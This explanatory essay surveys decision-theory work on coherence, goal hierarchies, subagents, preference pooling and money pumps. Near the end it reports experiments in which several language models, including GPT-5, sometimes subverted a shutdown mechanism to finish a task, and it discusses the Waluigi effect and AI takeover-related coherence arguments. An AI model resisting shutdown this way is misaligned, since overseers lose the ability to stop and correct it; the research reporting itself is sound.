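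The museum is such a case. The visitor would choose a 7-step journey over a 12-step one. If she takes the near door because it is the quickest way out, she gets the 12-step journey and fails Ahmed's test. She would do better if a guard locked that door. Ahmed proves that anyone who fails the test but foresees her own later choices would, in some situation, prefer to have an outcome forced on her. His example is a party guest who would choose one glass of wine from none, one or two, but always prefers the larger amount when there are only two options. If she accepts the first glass, she will accept the second, so she can have just one only by committing herself beforehand.

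An agent always meets Ahmed's standard if she uses one utility function and values every exit by the best outcome she can reach from it. Joint coherence is therefore sufficient for the standard when there is no uncertainty, but it is not necessary. The holidaymaker with cyclic preferences is a counterexample. She prefers Vienna to the Dolomites, the Dolomites to the Tatras, and the Tatras to Vienna. If one travel agency offers Vienna and the Tatras, and another offers the Dolomites and the Tatras, she will choose the Tatras at the first and the Dolomites at the second.

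If Vienna is the only trip she would accept when offered all three, neither agency will lead her to it, so no choice of means can serve her ends. If she would accept either Vienna or the Dolomites when offered all three, she can go to the second agency and be satisfied. Ahmed proves that, with these preferences, some way of choosing means works in every tree. She can therefore meet his standard even though no utility function represents her preferences between pairs of trips.

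This result also helps to show whether a fault lies in a person's ends or in her choice of means. The museum visitor's preference for shorter journeys is complete and transitive, so some choice of means would serve it, and the problem is how she chooses doors. The holidaymaker who would accept only Vienna has to change her ends.

One could object that a person with cyclic preferences is still confused, since she takes the Dolomites while preferring Vienna in a direct comparison. Ahmed answers that she has no reason to care. She accepted the Dolomites as an outcome from the start, and nobody can show her a sequence of choices that leads to an outcome she rejected. He wants a standard of rationality that can persuade the people who violate it, and he thinks stricter standards can't. Those who think a person can be irrational even when no argument would persuade her will find his standard too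 weak.

Ahmed extends the standard to uncertainty, which makes it more demanding. Suppose a coin toss decides between a fixed prize, if it lands heads, and a choice between Crete and Milan, if it lands tails. Before the toss, someone prefers to plan on Crete if the fixed prize is an opera ticket, but on Milan if it is a museum ticket. Once the coin lands tails, she has lost the fixed prize and faces the same choice either way. If she always chooses the same destination, she frustrates one of her advance preferences. Ahmed concludes that she is irrational. The extended standard therefore rules out violating a principle close to one of Savage's postulates, which resembles the independence axiom. The argument depends on treating the two choices after tails as the same, and someone who still minds what she might have won could dispute that.

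### Coherence relative to a goal

No one can test their choices against every possible sequence of decisions. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim argues that people can't have coherent preferences over everything, because they would have to grasp complete descriptions of the world. Requiring coherence only over everything relevant doesn't help much, since almost anything could be relevant to how one spends a weekend.

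Kim also cites evidence that people often form preferences only when a question comes up. In a 1999 experiment, students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days of holiday and one paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the better-paid job. But when asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday as good as the first job, most gave a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with more holiday.

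Kim begins with a single decision and the goal a person has adopted for it. The goal determines which of the person's values count and how to trade them off. The person is first-order rational if their preferences are coherent and fit that goal. Second-order rationality concerns whether they have chosen a suitable goal for the decision, and third-order rationality concerns whether they have a coherent strategy for choosing goals across several decisions.

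If the museum visitor's goal is to leave the room in as few steps as possible, choosing the near door is first-order rational. But she knows she wants to catch the tram, and the goal of reaching the stop quickly would have led to a better choice. She is therefore second-order irrational, or "myopic" in Kim's term. Kim gives the similar example of a man who dresses only for comfort and then unexpectedly meets the woman he has been pining for. He may reasonably regret having that goal, even though his clothes suited it.

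The visitor's choice also fails Ahmed's standard, but only Kim's separates a failure to follow a goal from a failure to choose a good one. A narrow goal can also be excusable under Kim's approach when looking further ahead would take too much effort. Suppose the visitor knows how far away the doors are but not which one leaves 10 more steps to walk and which leaves 3, and she thinks both possibilities are equally likely. Taking the near door gives an expected total of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 steps, against 10.5 for the far door. If she asks a guard first, she can expect to walk 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6 steps. Asking is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than walking 2.5 steps. Otherwise she can rationally leave by the near door, even if she later finds that it was the wrong one.

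It is hard for Kim to say where the assessment should stop, since a person can always ask whether her reason for adopting a goal was a good one. He leaves open whether rationality requires such higher-order deliberation at all, but suggests that some goals justify themselves. For example, a man who wants to be a good son, and uses that goal to decide which goals to adopt, will conclude that he should try to be a good son. But a visitor who wanted above all to leave rooms quickly could defend choosing the near door in the same way, at every order of deliberation. If she would still pick the 7-step journey in a direct choice between the two journeys, Ahmed's test would expose the conflict that her self-justifying goal conceals.

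## Hierarchies whose levels are agents

A company, its departments and its employees all have goals. Kulveit treats a collective as an agent when doing so helps to explain and predict what it does, a test he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The same test applies to the parts of one mind. If one part of a person reliably steers her towards cities and another towards quiet, we may predict her choices better by treating each part as an agent with its own preferences.

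Kulveit wants wholes and parts to be the same type of object. He therefore rejects, for example, a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract is not an agent. Majority rule also fails this requirement, because it can produce a cyclic group ranking even when every member's ranking is transitive. A weighted sum of utility functions meets it, because the sum is a utility function and can be a term in another sum one level up. Kulveit also wants to allow levels to differ in their beliefs and to have goals about one another, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal.

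In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo proposes treating an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests with some awareness of their situation. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others determines how they all develop. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but don't dominate the result.

Ngo wants to explain how agents can keep their goals while their concepts change. Suppose a medieval believer's chief goal is to get his soul into heaven, and he then stops believing in souls. He could drop the goal or adopt a related one, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. A utility function that only covers what happens to his soul does not determine which he should do. Ngo concedes that his assumption becomes less plausible for low-level goals, which are unlikely to be aware of anything.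 He also has no firm answer to why a later self would keep an agreement that an earlier, less informed self made.

One reader of Kulveit's dialogue objected that a single human mind is poorly described as several agents, an idea more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Another suggested a test for when a group acts as one agent. Under this test, we can ascribe intent to a decision if there are beliefs and utilities for which it is the only best choice. Suppose two people each toss a coin to choose heads or tails. Each toss can be the only best choice for someone who thinks the other person will exploit any predictable move. But the pair has nobody to outguess, so a random mixture of results can't be its only best choice, because the mixture is no better than the best result in it. Each person has intent, but the pair does not. If both choose heads without tossing a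 coin, the pair can have intent too.

### Dividing a cake

Ngo uses a cake to argue against combining subagents by a weighted sum. Alice and Bob each want as much of it as possible, and each one's utility equals the share he or she gets. They form a joint agent that gives Alice's utility a weight of w and Bob's a weight of 1 − w. If Alice's share is x, the joint agent's utility is

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x).

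The joint agent gives Alice the whole cake if w is above one half and gives Bob the whole cake if w is below one half. With equal weights, it is indifferent between all divisions, so if one person were slightly easier to supply, it would give that person everything. None of these agents prefers an equal split to every other division, although Alice and Bob would probably want their agreement to respect them both. No joint agent prefers a coin toss to both of the lopsided divisions either.

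A defender of weighted sums can reply that real people rarely value cake this way, since the first slice is usually worth more than the last. If each person's utility is the square root of their share, equal weights lead to an equal split, and unequal weights to an unequal but less extreme one. With w = 0.6, Alice gets about 69 per cent of the cake.

This reply does not help if Alice and Bob are competing for something they can't divide, such as the last seat on a plane. They can share only the chance of getting it, and expected utility is always linear in probability. If getting the seat is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, the formula for the cake still applies, with x as Alice's chance.

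The defender can also count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. "Alice gets the seat after a fair toss" would then be a different outcome from "Alice gets the seat because her weight is larger", and both people might value the fair version more. The joint agent can then prefer the toss without violating any axiom. As with the mug that Emily refused to swap, the added detail needs independent support. People's complaints about unfair procedures are some evidence that they care about fairness.

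Ngo prefers to question the independence axiom, partly because of Scott Garrabrant's work on "geometric rationality", in which Garrabrant argues that the result of bargaining need not satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. One such bargaining rule maximises the product of the members' expected utilities. If either Alice or Bob is certain to get the seat, the other's expected utility is 0, so the product is 0. If they toss a coin for it, each has an expected utility of 0.5 and the product is 0.25. The joint agent therefore prefers the coin toss to either outcome, which violates the independence axiom.

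### Agents as probability distributions

Lee and colleagues meet Kulveit's requirement by representing both members and groups as probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. An agent's probabilities describe what it predicts and tends to bring about, and it counts as preferring the outcomes to which it gives higher probability. Agent i's utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), the natural logarithm of the probability that i gives o. An agent that gives Vienna a probability of 0.8 and Milan 0.2 has a utility of about −0.22 for Vienna and −1.61 for Milan.

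We can recover the probabilities from the utilities with the softmax function at a temperature of 1, so the unit of utility is no longer arbitrary. If we double both utilities, Vienna goes from 4 times as probable as Milan to 16 times, whereas in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory the preferences would stay the same.

To combine n agents, Lee and colleagues give each one a weight βᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and use logarithmic pooling:

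P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × ... × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, minus a constant. The group's utility function therefore has the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires. However, the group draws an outcome at random from P, so it does not always choose the best one.

A member's welfare under the pool is its expected utility, Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o). The member gains if this is higher than its welfare under its own distribution, Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o). A group is strictly unanimous if every member gains.

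### Why two agents can't both gain with two outcomes

Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing between Vienna and Crete. Let x₁ be the probability that Alice gives Vienna, x₂ the probability that Bob gives it, and x its probability under the pool. Alice's welfare under the pool is

x log x₁ + (1 − x) log(1 − x₁).

Since x₁ is fixed, this is a linear function of x. Subtracting her welfare under her own distribution, where x equals x₁, gives her gain:

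(x − x₁) × log(x₁ / (1 − x₁)).

The logarithm is positive if x₁ is above one half and negative if it is below. So Alice gains when the pool assigns a higher probability than she does to whichever of Vienna and Crete she favours. Bob's gain has the same form.

The odds of Vienna under the pool, x/(1 − x), are a weighted geometric mean of Alice's and Bob's odds, so if the two disagree and both have positive weight, x lies strictly between x₁ and x₂. Suppose Alice gives Vienna the lower probability. The pool's probability is then higher than hers and lower than Bob's, so she gains only if x₁ is above one half, and he gains only if x₂ is below one half. They can't both gain, because x₁ is less than x₂.

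For example, if Alice gives Vienna a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.9, pooling with equal weights gives about 0.79. Alice's welfare rises from −0.67 to −0.60, but Bob's falls from −0.33 to −0.58. In larger groups, the same argument applies to the members with the lowest and highest probabilities for Vienna, so at least one member loses welfare unless they all agree.

### Three outcomes

Now suppose they are also considering the Dolomites. Both strongly favour Crete, but Alice sometimes goes to Vienna and Bob sometimes goes to the Dolomites:

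| | Vienna | Dolomites | Crete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.799 |
| Bob | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.799 |
| Pool, with equal weights | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.966 |

To find the pool, we multiply their two probabilities for each trip and take the square root. This gives 0.014 for Vienna, 0.014 for the Dolomites and 0.799 for Crete, which add up to 0.827. We divide each result by that sum to get the last row.

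Alice's utilities for the three trips are −1.61, −6.91 and −0.22. Her welfare is about −0.51 under her own distribution and −0.36 under the pool, and Bob's is the same by symmetry. Both gain because the pool nearly eliminates the trips that only one of them would take. For Alice, this outweighs the greater risk of ending up in the Dolomites.

Lee and colleagues generalise this example to any number of agents and any weights, as long as no agent has all the weight. Their construction has n + 1 outcomes for n agents. All the agents favour one shared outcome, and each occasionally brings about a private outcome of its own. With only three outcomes, a larger group can consist of several agents very similar to Alice and several very similar to Bob.

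A third outcome makes a joint gain possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose Alice and Bob can give the cake to Alice, give it to Bob or halve it, and their utilities equal their shares. Softmax gives Alice probabilities of about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31 for these outcomes, and gives Bob the same with the first two swapped. With equal weights, the three divisions have equal total utility, so the pool gives each a probability of one third. Alice's and Bob's expected shares each fall from 0.66 to 0.5. Lee and colleagues prove that no agent can gain from a pool that makes all outcomes equally probable. They also construct groups whose members concentrate their probability on different outcomes, so that no weights above a given minimum let everyone gain.

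### Linear pooling

The simplest alternative is linear pooling, which takes the weighted average of the probabilities. It has the same effect as drawing a member at random and letting that member decide. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's linear pool gives Vienna and the Dolomites about 0.10 each and leaves Crete at 0.799. Alice loses half her probability of Vienna to the Dolomites and gains nothing in return, so her welfare falls from −0.51 to −1.04.

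Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool never gives a gain to one member without a loss to another, however many outcomes there are. Their proof divides a member's gain into three parts:

gain = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pool is from the member's distribution and is never negative. Averaging different distributions always gives a distribution with higher entropy than the members' average entropy. The weighted average of the gains under linear pooling is therefore negative, so at least one member loses.

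A logarithmic pool can have lower entropy than its members. Alice's gain is about 0.15, the sum of three parts (0.51 − 0.17 − 0.19).

### Composition across several levels

If the members of a group are groups themselves, we can pool their probabilities level by level or all at once. Lee and colleagues show that both methods give the same result if we multiply the weights down the levels, as in a tree of goals. Multiplying the weights works here because the logarithms of the probabilities add.

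The members' gains do not carry over in the same way. Suppose we divide Alice into two subagents with equal weights:

| | Vienna | Dolomites | Crete | Welfare alone | Welfare in the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightseeing | 0.712 | 0.004 | 0.284 | −0.62 | −1.32 |
| Beach | 0.024 | 0.0001 | 0.975 | −0.12 | −0.24 |
| Alice | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.799 | −0.51 | −0.36 |

Pooling the two subagents gives back Alice's distribution, so the family's distribution does not change. Alice still gains from joining the family, but both of her subagents lose. Sightseeing loses because the family almost always goes to Crete, and Beach loses because the family goes elsewhere slightly more often than Beach would alone.

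Lee and colleagues prove that a member's gain need not extend to its subagents, even if every member of the original group gained. Exact copies of a member all gain as much as the member does. But if we divide a whole group's distribution into slight variants of itself, the variants can't all gain, except perhaps in a special case. To a first approximation, their weighted gains add up to zero. Whether a group benefits everyone in it can therefore depend on the level at which we stop dividing it.

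The group's distribution also reveals little about its members. Suppose a traveller gives Vienna 0.5, Crete 0.3 and Brittany 0.2. She could contain a subagent that gives Brittany 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each if its partner gives Vienna about 0.72, Crete 0.26 and Brittany 0.01, because the two pool to her distribution with equal weights. Lee and colleagues prove that we can divide any distribution with no zeros in this way into any number of different subagents, and choose some of them in advance. They accept that these subagents need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained neural network. An observer needs other evidence to tell which subagents an agent really has, such as how its behaviour changes when one part stops working.

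Lee and colleagues also study what happens when the weight of one favoured member rises but the group's distribution stays almost the same. They use this to model the "Waluigi effect" in language models, in which training a model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit hostile replies. Their inequality implies that either members opposed to the favoured one gain weight or members similar to it lose weight. They also describe a special case that can't occur, in which only one member is opposed and no similar member loses weight. They conclude that the opposed member's weight must rise, but the weights add up to 1, so it would have to fall to offset the favoured member's gain. The group's distribution would then move towards the favoured member by more than the theorem allows.

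### Does a higher score mean that a goal is better served?

Lee and colleagues choose the logarithm because developers train language models to give a high log probability to their training text. Training changes the model's probabilities to fit fixed data, whereas the definition of welfare holds the member's probabilities fixed and varies the distribution of outcomes. A weather forecaster who correctly gives rain a probability of 0.8 has an expected log score of −0.50. If it rained every day and she kept to her forecast, her score would rise to −0.22, but this does not mean that she wants rain. A higher score serves an agent's goals only if the agent's probabilities express what it wants as well as what it expects. Jeffrey and Savage both treat wants and expectations separately.

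Even if we accept that reading, Alice doesn't need Bob to raise her welfare. If she squares her own probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the probability of Crete rises to 0.94 and her welfare to −0.31, compared with −0.36 with Bob. If she always went to Crete, her welfare would be −0.22. She gains from joining Bob because it makes her choice less random, and she can make it even less random on her own.

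She may go to Vienna sometimes because she values variety. If we measure the value of variety by entropy and add it to her expected utility, her total welfare under any distribution P is −KL(P‖P₁). This is 0 under her own distribution P₁ and negative under every other, so no group with a different distribution could benefit her. In the example, joining Bob would lower her welfare by 0.19.

The threshold of three outcomes therefore depends on how we measure welfare. The table shows whether two agents with different distributions can both gain from logarithmic pooling:

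| Measure of welfare | Two outcomes | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with utilities unrelated to the agent's own probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Expected log of the agent's own probability | No | Yes |
| Expected value of the agent's own probability | No | Yes |
| Expected log of the agent's own probability, plus entropy | No | No |

Lee and colleagues prove the first row before they link welfare to the logarithm. Suppose there are two outcomes, and Alice assigns Vienna a probability of 0.9 but wants Crete, while Bob assigns Crete 0.9 but wants Vienna. An equal pool gives each trip 0.5, so the probability of the trip each person wants rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If the probabilities are beliefs, both have only become more hopeful, and if they describe actions, both were acting against their own wishes before they joined.

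The logarithm matters less, because the proof for two outcomes requires only that each agent prefer the outcome to which it assigns the higher probability. The proof therefore works for any utility function that increases with the agent's own probability. In the original example, which has three outcomes, Alice's welfare still rises, from 0.68 to 0.78, if her utilities are her probabilities rather than their logarithms.

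Alice and Bob gained in that example because they already had the same favourite. Suppose instead that Alice gives Vienna 0.8, the Dolomites 0.001 and Crete 0.199, and Bob gives the Dolomites 0.8, Vienna 0.001 and Crete 0.199. Crete is now only an acceptable second choice for both. The pool gives Crete a probability of about 0.78, and each person's welfare falls from −0.51 to −2.05, so by the definition neither benefits from joining.

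But −0.51 is what each would get by deciding alone, which is impossible if they have to travel together. If the alternative is to toss a coin to choose who decides, their welfare is that of the linear pool, about −3.18. Both would then prefer to compromise on Crete most of the time.

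## What disagreement between levels means for expected-utility models

Even one person can want things that pull in different directions, and this suggests an argument against describing her by a utility function:

- An agent has preferences at several levels, such as goals, subgoals and options.
- She does not derive all of them from the preferences at one level.
- Preferences at different levels often conflict.
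- Therefore, no single utility function describes her.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the claim that people's behaviour approximately maximises a utility function from the claim that rational agents maximise expected utility. Conflicts between levels of a goal hierarchy count most directly against the first claim. The second could still be true however common these conflicts are, because the people who have them may just be irrational.

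### Testing the premises

People have preferences at several levels. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes Bob, who thinks of himself as a vegan and as a good family member. Being a vegan affects his daily shopping, while his loyalty to his family mostly affects him when he visits his home town. The two clash when his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. Whether or not he eats it, he will feel guilty, and he may make up for it later by donating to an animal charity or being especially warm towards his family.

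Bob can feel guilty and still have a utility function. Suppose that refusing the chicken lowers his utility by 4 because it hurts family harmony, and eating it lowers his utility by 6 because he is a vegan. He should refuse, and he will still regret the lost harmony. But the post also suggests that a preference affects Bob's choices more when he is paying attention to it. Suppose the weight of family harmony doubles once he sits down at the table. Refusing would now lower his utility by 8, so he eats the chicken, although he would have refused if he had decided on the train. No utility function over "chicken" and "no chicken" fits both decisions.

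It is also plausible that people do not derive all their preferences from one level. Someone may prefer holidays abroad because her parents did, but prefer a certain cottage in her own country to Crete because she has been to both. Rankings with separate origins can still be consistent with each other, though, and when there are only two goals to rank, even random rankings agree half the time.

The argument depends on how often levels really conflict. Many apparent conflicts come from a change of belief, a change in who controls the choice, or an incomplete description of the outcomes. We can't tell from May's experiment how many conflicts would remain after ruling these out, because his students only compared partners with each other, never goals with options.

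If a real conflict remains, no utility function yields every ranking the agent has, though one may still describe everything she does. Suppose she always books holidays by comparing particular trips, and mentions her preference for going abroad only in conversation. A utility function over trips could predict all her bookings. The conflict therefore counts against a utility model of her behaviour only if both levels guide her choices.

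### Making one level basic

Defenders of expected utility usually reply that an agent's real preferences concern fully described outcomes, and that the value of every goal follows from them by Jeffrey's formula or the maximum rule. On this view, the levels can't conflict, because only one of them is independent. If an agent says she prefers going abroad but the formula gives home the higher value, she is wrong about her own preferences.

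Expected-utility models treat the most specific level, that of outcomes, as basic. One reason is that utilities for outcomes, together with beliefs, determine the value of every goal, whereas a list of goals leaves most comparisons between outcomes open. This makes outcomes convenient for the theorist, but it does not show that people's preferences start there. People are often surer of their broad goals than of how they rank particular options.

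The reply also needs a limit on how much an outcome may include. Emily's reluctance to swap her mug made sense once the outcome included giving up something she owned. If we keep adding such facts, we end up assigning utilities to whole histories, which are complete courses of events that include the agent's own actions. A utility function over histories can fit any behaviour. We can give a history a utility of 1 if the agent acts throughout it exactly as she actually would, and 0 otherwise, so that whatever she does has the highest possible expected utility. By this standard, even a stone is a perfect maximiser, as is a woman who keeps paying to exchange two holidays back and forth.

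We would have to know in advance what she will do in every situation to write this function down, so it can't help us predict anything. We can avoid the problem by restricting what utilities may depend on, for example to the trip she takes and the money she has left. Paying to go in a circle then counts as evidence against the model.

Another way is to require that the function be short. As *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* points out, the original purpose of utility functions was to describe preferences compactly. Twenty trips form 190 pairs, but 20 numbers are enough to give a person's preferences between all of them, and between lotteries over the trips. The function over histories doesn't shorten the description, because it lists her behaviour case by case.

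*Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses prediction to test whether to treat an animal as coherent, and compares a rat with an infected ant. Treating the rat as directed towards food helps us predict what it will do during an experiment. Treating the ant as coherent over a whole day makes our predictions worse, because some of its behaviour promotes its own survival and reproduction and some does the opposite. We can apply the same test to the levels of a person's goal hierarchy. If one utility function predicts her choices of goals and trips about as well as two separate functions do, we have little reason to use two. If it often fails where the separate functions succeed, her levels conflict, and we would miss that by using a single function.

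### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose a traveller has a voucher for a holiday at home. A travel agent offers to exchange it for a holiday abroad if she pays €10, and she accepts because she prefers going abroad. He then shows her the particular trips, which are a lakeside cottage at home and Brittany abroad. She prefers the cottage, so she pays another €10 to change back. She now has the voucher she started with and €20 less.

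Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a loss of this kind to criticise cyclic preferences in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His example is someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person pays a penny to trade a mushroom slice for pineapple, then trades pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom at no charge. They end up with the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the first slice would have been strictly better.

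But the traveller may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the cottage is worth €100 to her, and she at first thought the holiday abroad was equally likely to be in Crete, worth €200, or Brittany, worth €40. Going abroad was then worth an expected €120, so it made sense to pay €10 to swap the cottage for it. When she learned that it was Brittany, it made sense to pay €10 to get the cottage back. Accepting the first offer and changing back if necessary had an expected value of 0.5 × 190 + 0.5 × 80 = €135, compared with €100 for keeping the cottage, so her €20 loss was due to bad luck.

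Now suppose she knew from the start that "abroad" meant Brittany and "home" meant the cottage. Both offers then concern the same two holidays, but she may not have connected the descriptions, perhaps because "abroad" made her think of foreign holidays in general. We can test this by telling her, before she pays anything, that both offers are about Brittany and the cottage. If she then revises one of her preferences, she had only failed to connect the descriptions. If she still pays for "a holiday abroad" and then for "the cottage", her preferences depend on the wording, and the travel agent can take €20 from her as often as he likes.

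She could also keep both preferences and avoid the loss by thinking ahead. If she expects the second offer, she can work out that accepting the first will leave her with the cottage and €20 less, so she declines, even though her levels conflict as much as before. Whether she pays twice is therefore weak evidence of whether her levels conflict. The loss also does not show which level she should correct, since she would avoid it by ranking either the cottage or Brittany first at both levels.

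### Do coherence arguments establish completeness?

Yudkowsky concludes more broadly that we can view any agent who avoids dominated strategies as having consistent utilities and probabilities. One of his examples is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, and a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If he pays for the transplant but not the machine, he could save more lives by moving the money. To rule out every improvement of this kind, he has to act roughly as if a life had a consistent price. But he has a single aim that ranks all his options, and someone with several aims may have no such ranking.

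Some AI safety researchers have used coherence arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave like maximisers of expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that none of the theorems they cite shows that all other agents risk following a dominated strategy. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive a utility function from axioms and are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability would accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they place no constraints on preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

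Philosophers have also defended the axioms with money pumps, sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by her own standards. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives one for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so his defense of all four axioms depends on whether the money pump for completeness works.

Suppose the traveller has no preference between the cottage and Crete, and a €10 difference in price would not give her one. If she has a voucher for the cottage, she might exchange it for Crete, then pay €10 to exchange Crete for the cottage. She would end up worse off than she started, with the same voucher and €10 less. Thornley answers that her preferences permit these exchanges but do not force her to make them. She could follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option she has already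 turned down. After giving up the cottage, she would then refuse to pay to get it back, and would keep Crete.

Thornley argues that this rule never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can predict her own choices. She will go on to a second choice only if it can lead to an option no worse than what she is giving up, and the rule lets her take that option. No forbidden option can be better than this permitted one. The forbidden options are all worse than what she gave up, so if one of them were better than the permitted option, the permitted option would also be worse than what she gave up, by transitivity.

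One critic replied that all theorems have assumptions and offered a simple coherence theorem. If an agent has a price for every swap, and no circular sequence of swaps can drain its money, its preferences contain no cycles. The critic acknowledged that having a price for every swap already amounts to completeness. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that showing an agent has no cycles in its preferences is much weaker than showing it maximises expected utility.

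The two agreed that coherence arguments can't show that an AI system will have goals at all. According to *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, a superintelligent system would still quite likely be goal-directed by default, for reasons of economic efficiency. Developers could therefore look for efficient designs that aren't goal-directed, an option they wouldn't have if intelligence were proven to require goals.

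The dispute matters in practice for someone whose levels disagree. If she acts on opposite rankings of the same two holidays, she may pay to swap one for the other and then pay again to swap back. If the disagreement leaves her with no preference between them, she can avoid that loss.

### Committees with a veto

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. It does not list conflict between levels separately, but researchers have proposed several revisions of the theory that could accommodate it.

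The traveller could drop completeness by requiring both levels to approve any exchange. Among goals she prefers going abroad, but among trips she prefers the cottage, so she would refuse to swap either voucher for the other. Wentworth originally argued that such an agent, which he modelled as a committee of subagents, each with a veto, is safe from exploitation even though no utility function describes it.

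He and Lorell take this back in *Why Not Subagents?*, where they argue that the committee would do better to complete its preferences. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. We can't treat their missing preferences between anchovy and the other two toppings as ties, because mushroom and pepperoni would then both have the same utility as anchovy, and so the same utility as each other.

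Suppose half the time John and David have mushroom and can change to anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can change to pepperoni. With the vetoes they never change, and the average result is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If they sign a contract to give up both vetoes, they always change, and the averages rise to 2 and 2.5 because they get anchovy as often as before but pepperoni instead of mushroom.

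The contract needs adjusting if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose John and David can change from anchovy to pepperoni three-quarters of the time, and from mushroom to anchovy one-quarter of the time. If both always gave up their vetoes, David's average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. If John always gives up his veto but David gives up his with probability one-third, David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

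Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract like this is available whenever preferences are "strongly incomplete", meaning that the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Wang looks for this pattern when he asks whether a slight improvement would settle the choice of Sartre's student. If the pattern never occurs, we can treat every missing preference as a tie and construct a utility function.

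If the traveller can choose only between Brittany and the cottage, she has nothing to gain from a contract between her two levels. If she can also choose a second cottage that both levels prefer to the first, her preferences are strongly incomplete. The levels could then agree to some exchanges they would otherwise veto, so over many holidays she would get the better cottage more often.

The argument is informal, and Wentworth and Lorell mention several problems with it. It assumes that John and David expect the same offers. It also assumes that they ignore the future when they veto a topping but plan for it when they sign the contract. Thornley's case also differs because his agent knows which trades are coming and wants to avoid a worse outcome than it could have had, while John and David know only how common each offer is and gain on average. The contract therefore doesn't refute Thornley's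 rule, but it gives agents who face many random offers a reason to fill the gaps in their preferences.

People can also fill a gap in their preferences by deliberating until they form one, without learning new facts. Wang considers it entirely appropriate to pick at random between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but a coin toss seems unfitting for a student deciding whether to leave his mother. The same objection would apply to a contract that completed the student's preferences at random.

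*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that people who have to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to a machine. They may choose at random, and so reverse their choice when they see the same options again. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually without letting people say that they can't compare the two.

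### Strict priority between levels

Benavoli and colleagues also consider agents who give one level strict priority. Such an agent has a lexicographic utility, a list of numbers in which each later number matters only when the earlier ones tie. If the traveller puts her goals first, she pays €10 to go abroad and then refuses to change back, because no trip at home can make up for not being abroad.

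Giving one goal strict priority over another violates the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory. Suppose a traveler's first priority is safety and her second is excitement. She prefers a safe, exciting trip to a safe, dull one, and prefers both to a dangerous one. Continuity requires that some gamble between the safe, exciting trip and the dangerous one be exactly as good to her as the dull trip. No such gamble exists, because she prefers the dull trip to any gamble with even a tiny chance of danger, and if there is no danger at all, she prefers the exciting trip.

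Benavoli and colleagues apply this to the problem of building a useful AI system that doesn't resist shutdown. If the system maximizes the sum of its task's value and a reward of 100 for obeying a shutdown instruction, it will disobey in order to finish a task worth 150. If obeying the instruction has strict priority, the system will obey no matter how valuable the task is.

Stating a priority does not guarantee that a system will act on it. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. The general instructions in a model's system prompt are supposed to take precedence over users' requests. Yet most of the models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

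When cost had strict priority, a saving of one euro could decide the choice. Uncertainty makes this problem worse. Two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the traveller's second priority hardly ever matters. She could treat tiny differences in risk as ties, but a series of tiny differences can add up to a large one, so her ties would not be transitive.

### Fairness between levels

Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. His agent has several utility functions, each with a weight, and ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric mean of their expected utilities. With equal weights, this is the same as ranking by the product of the expected utilities, which Alice and Bob could use to decide who gets the last seat on a plane.

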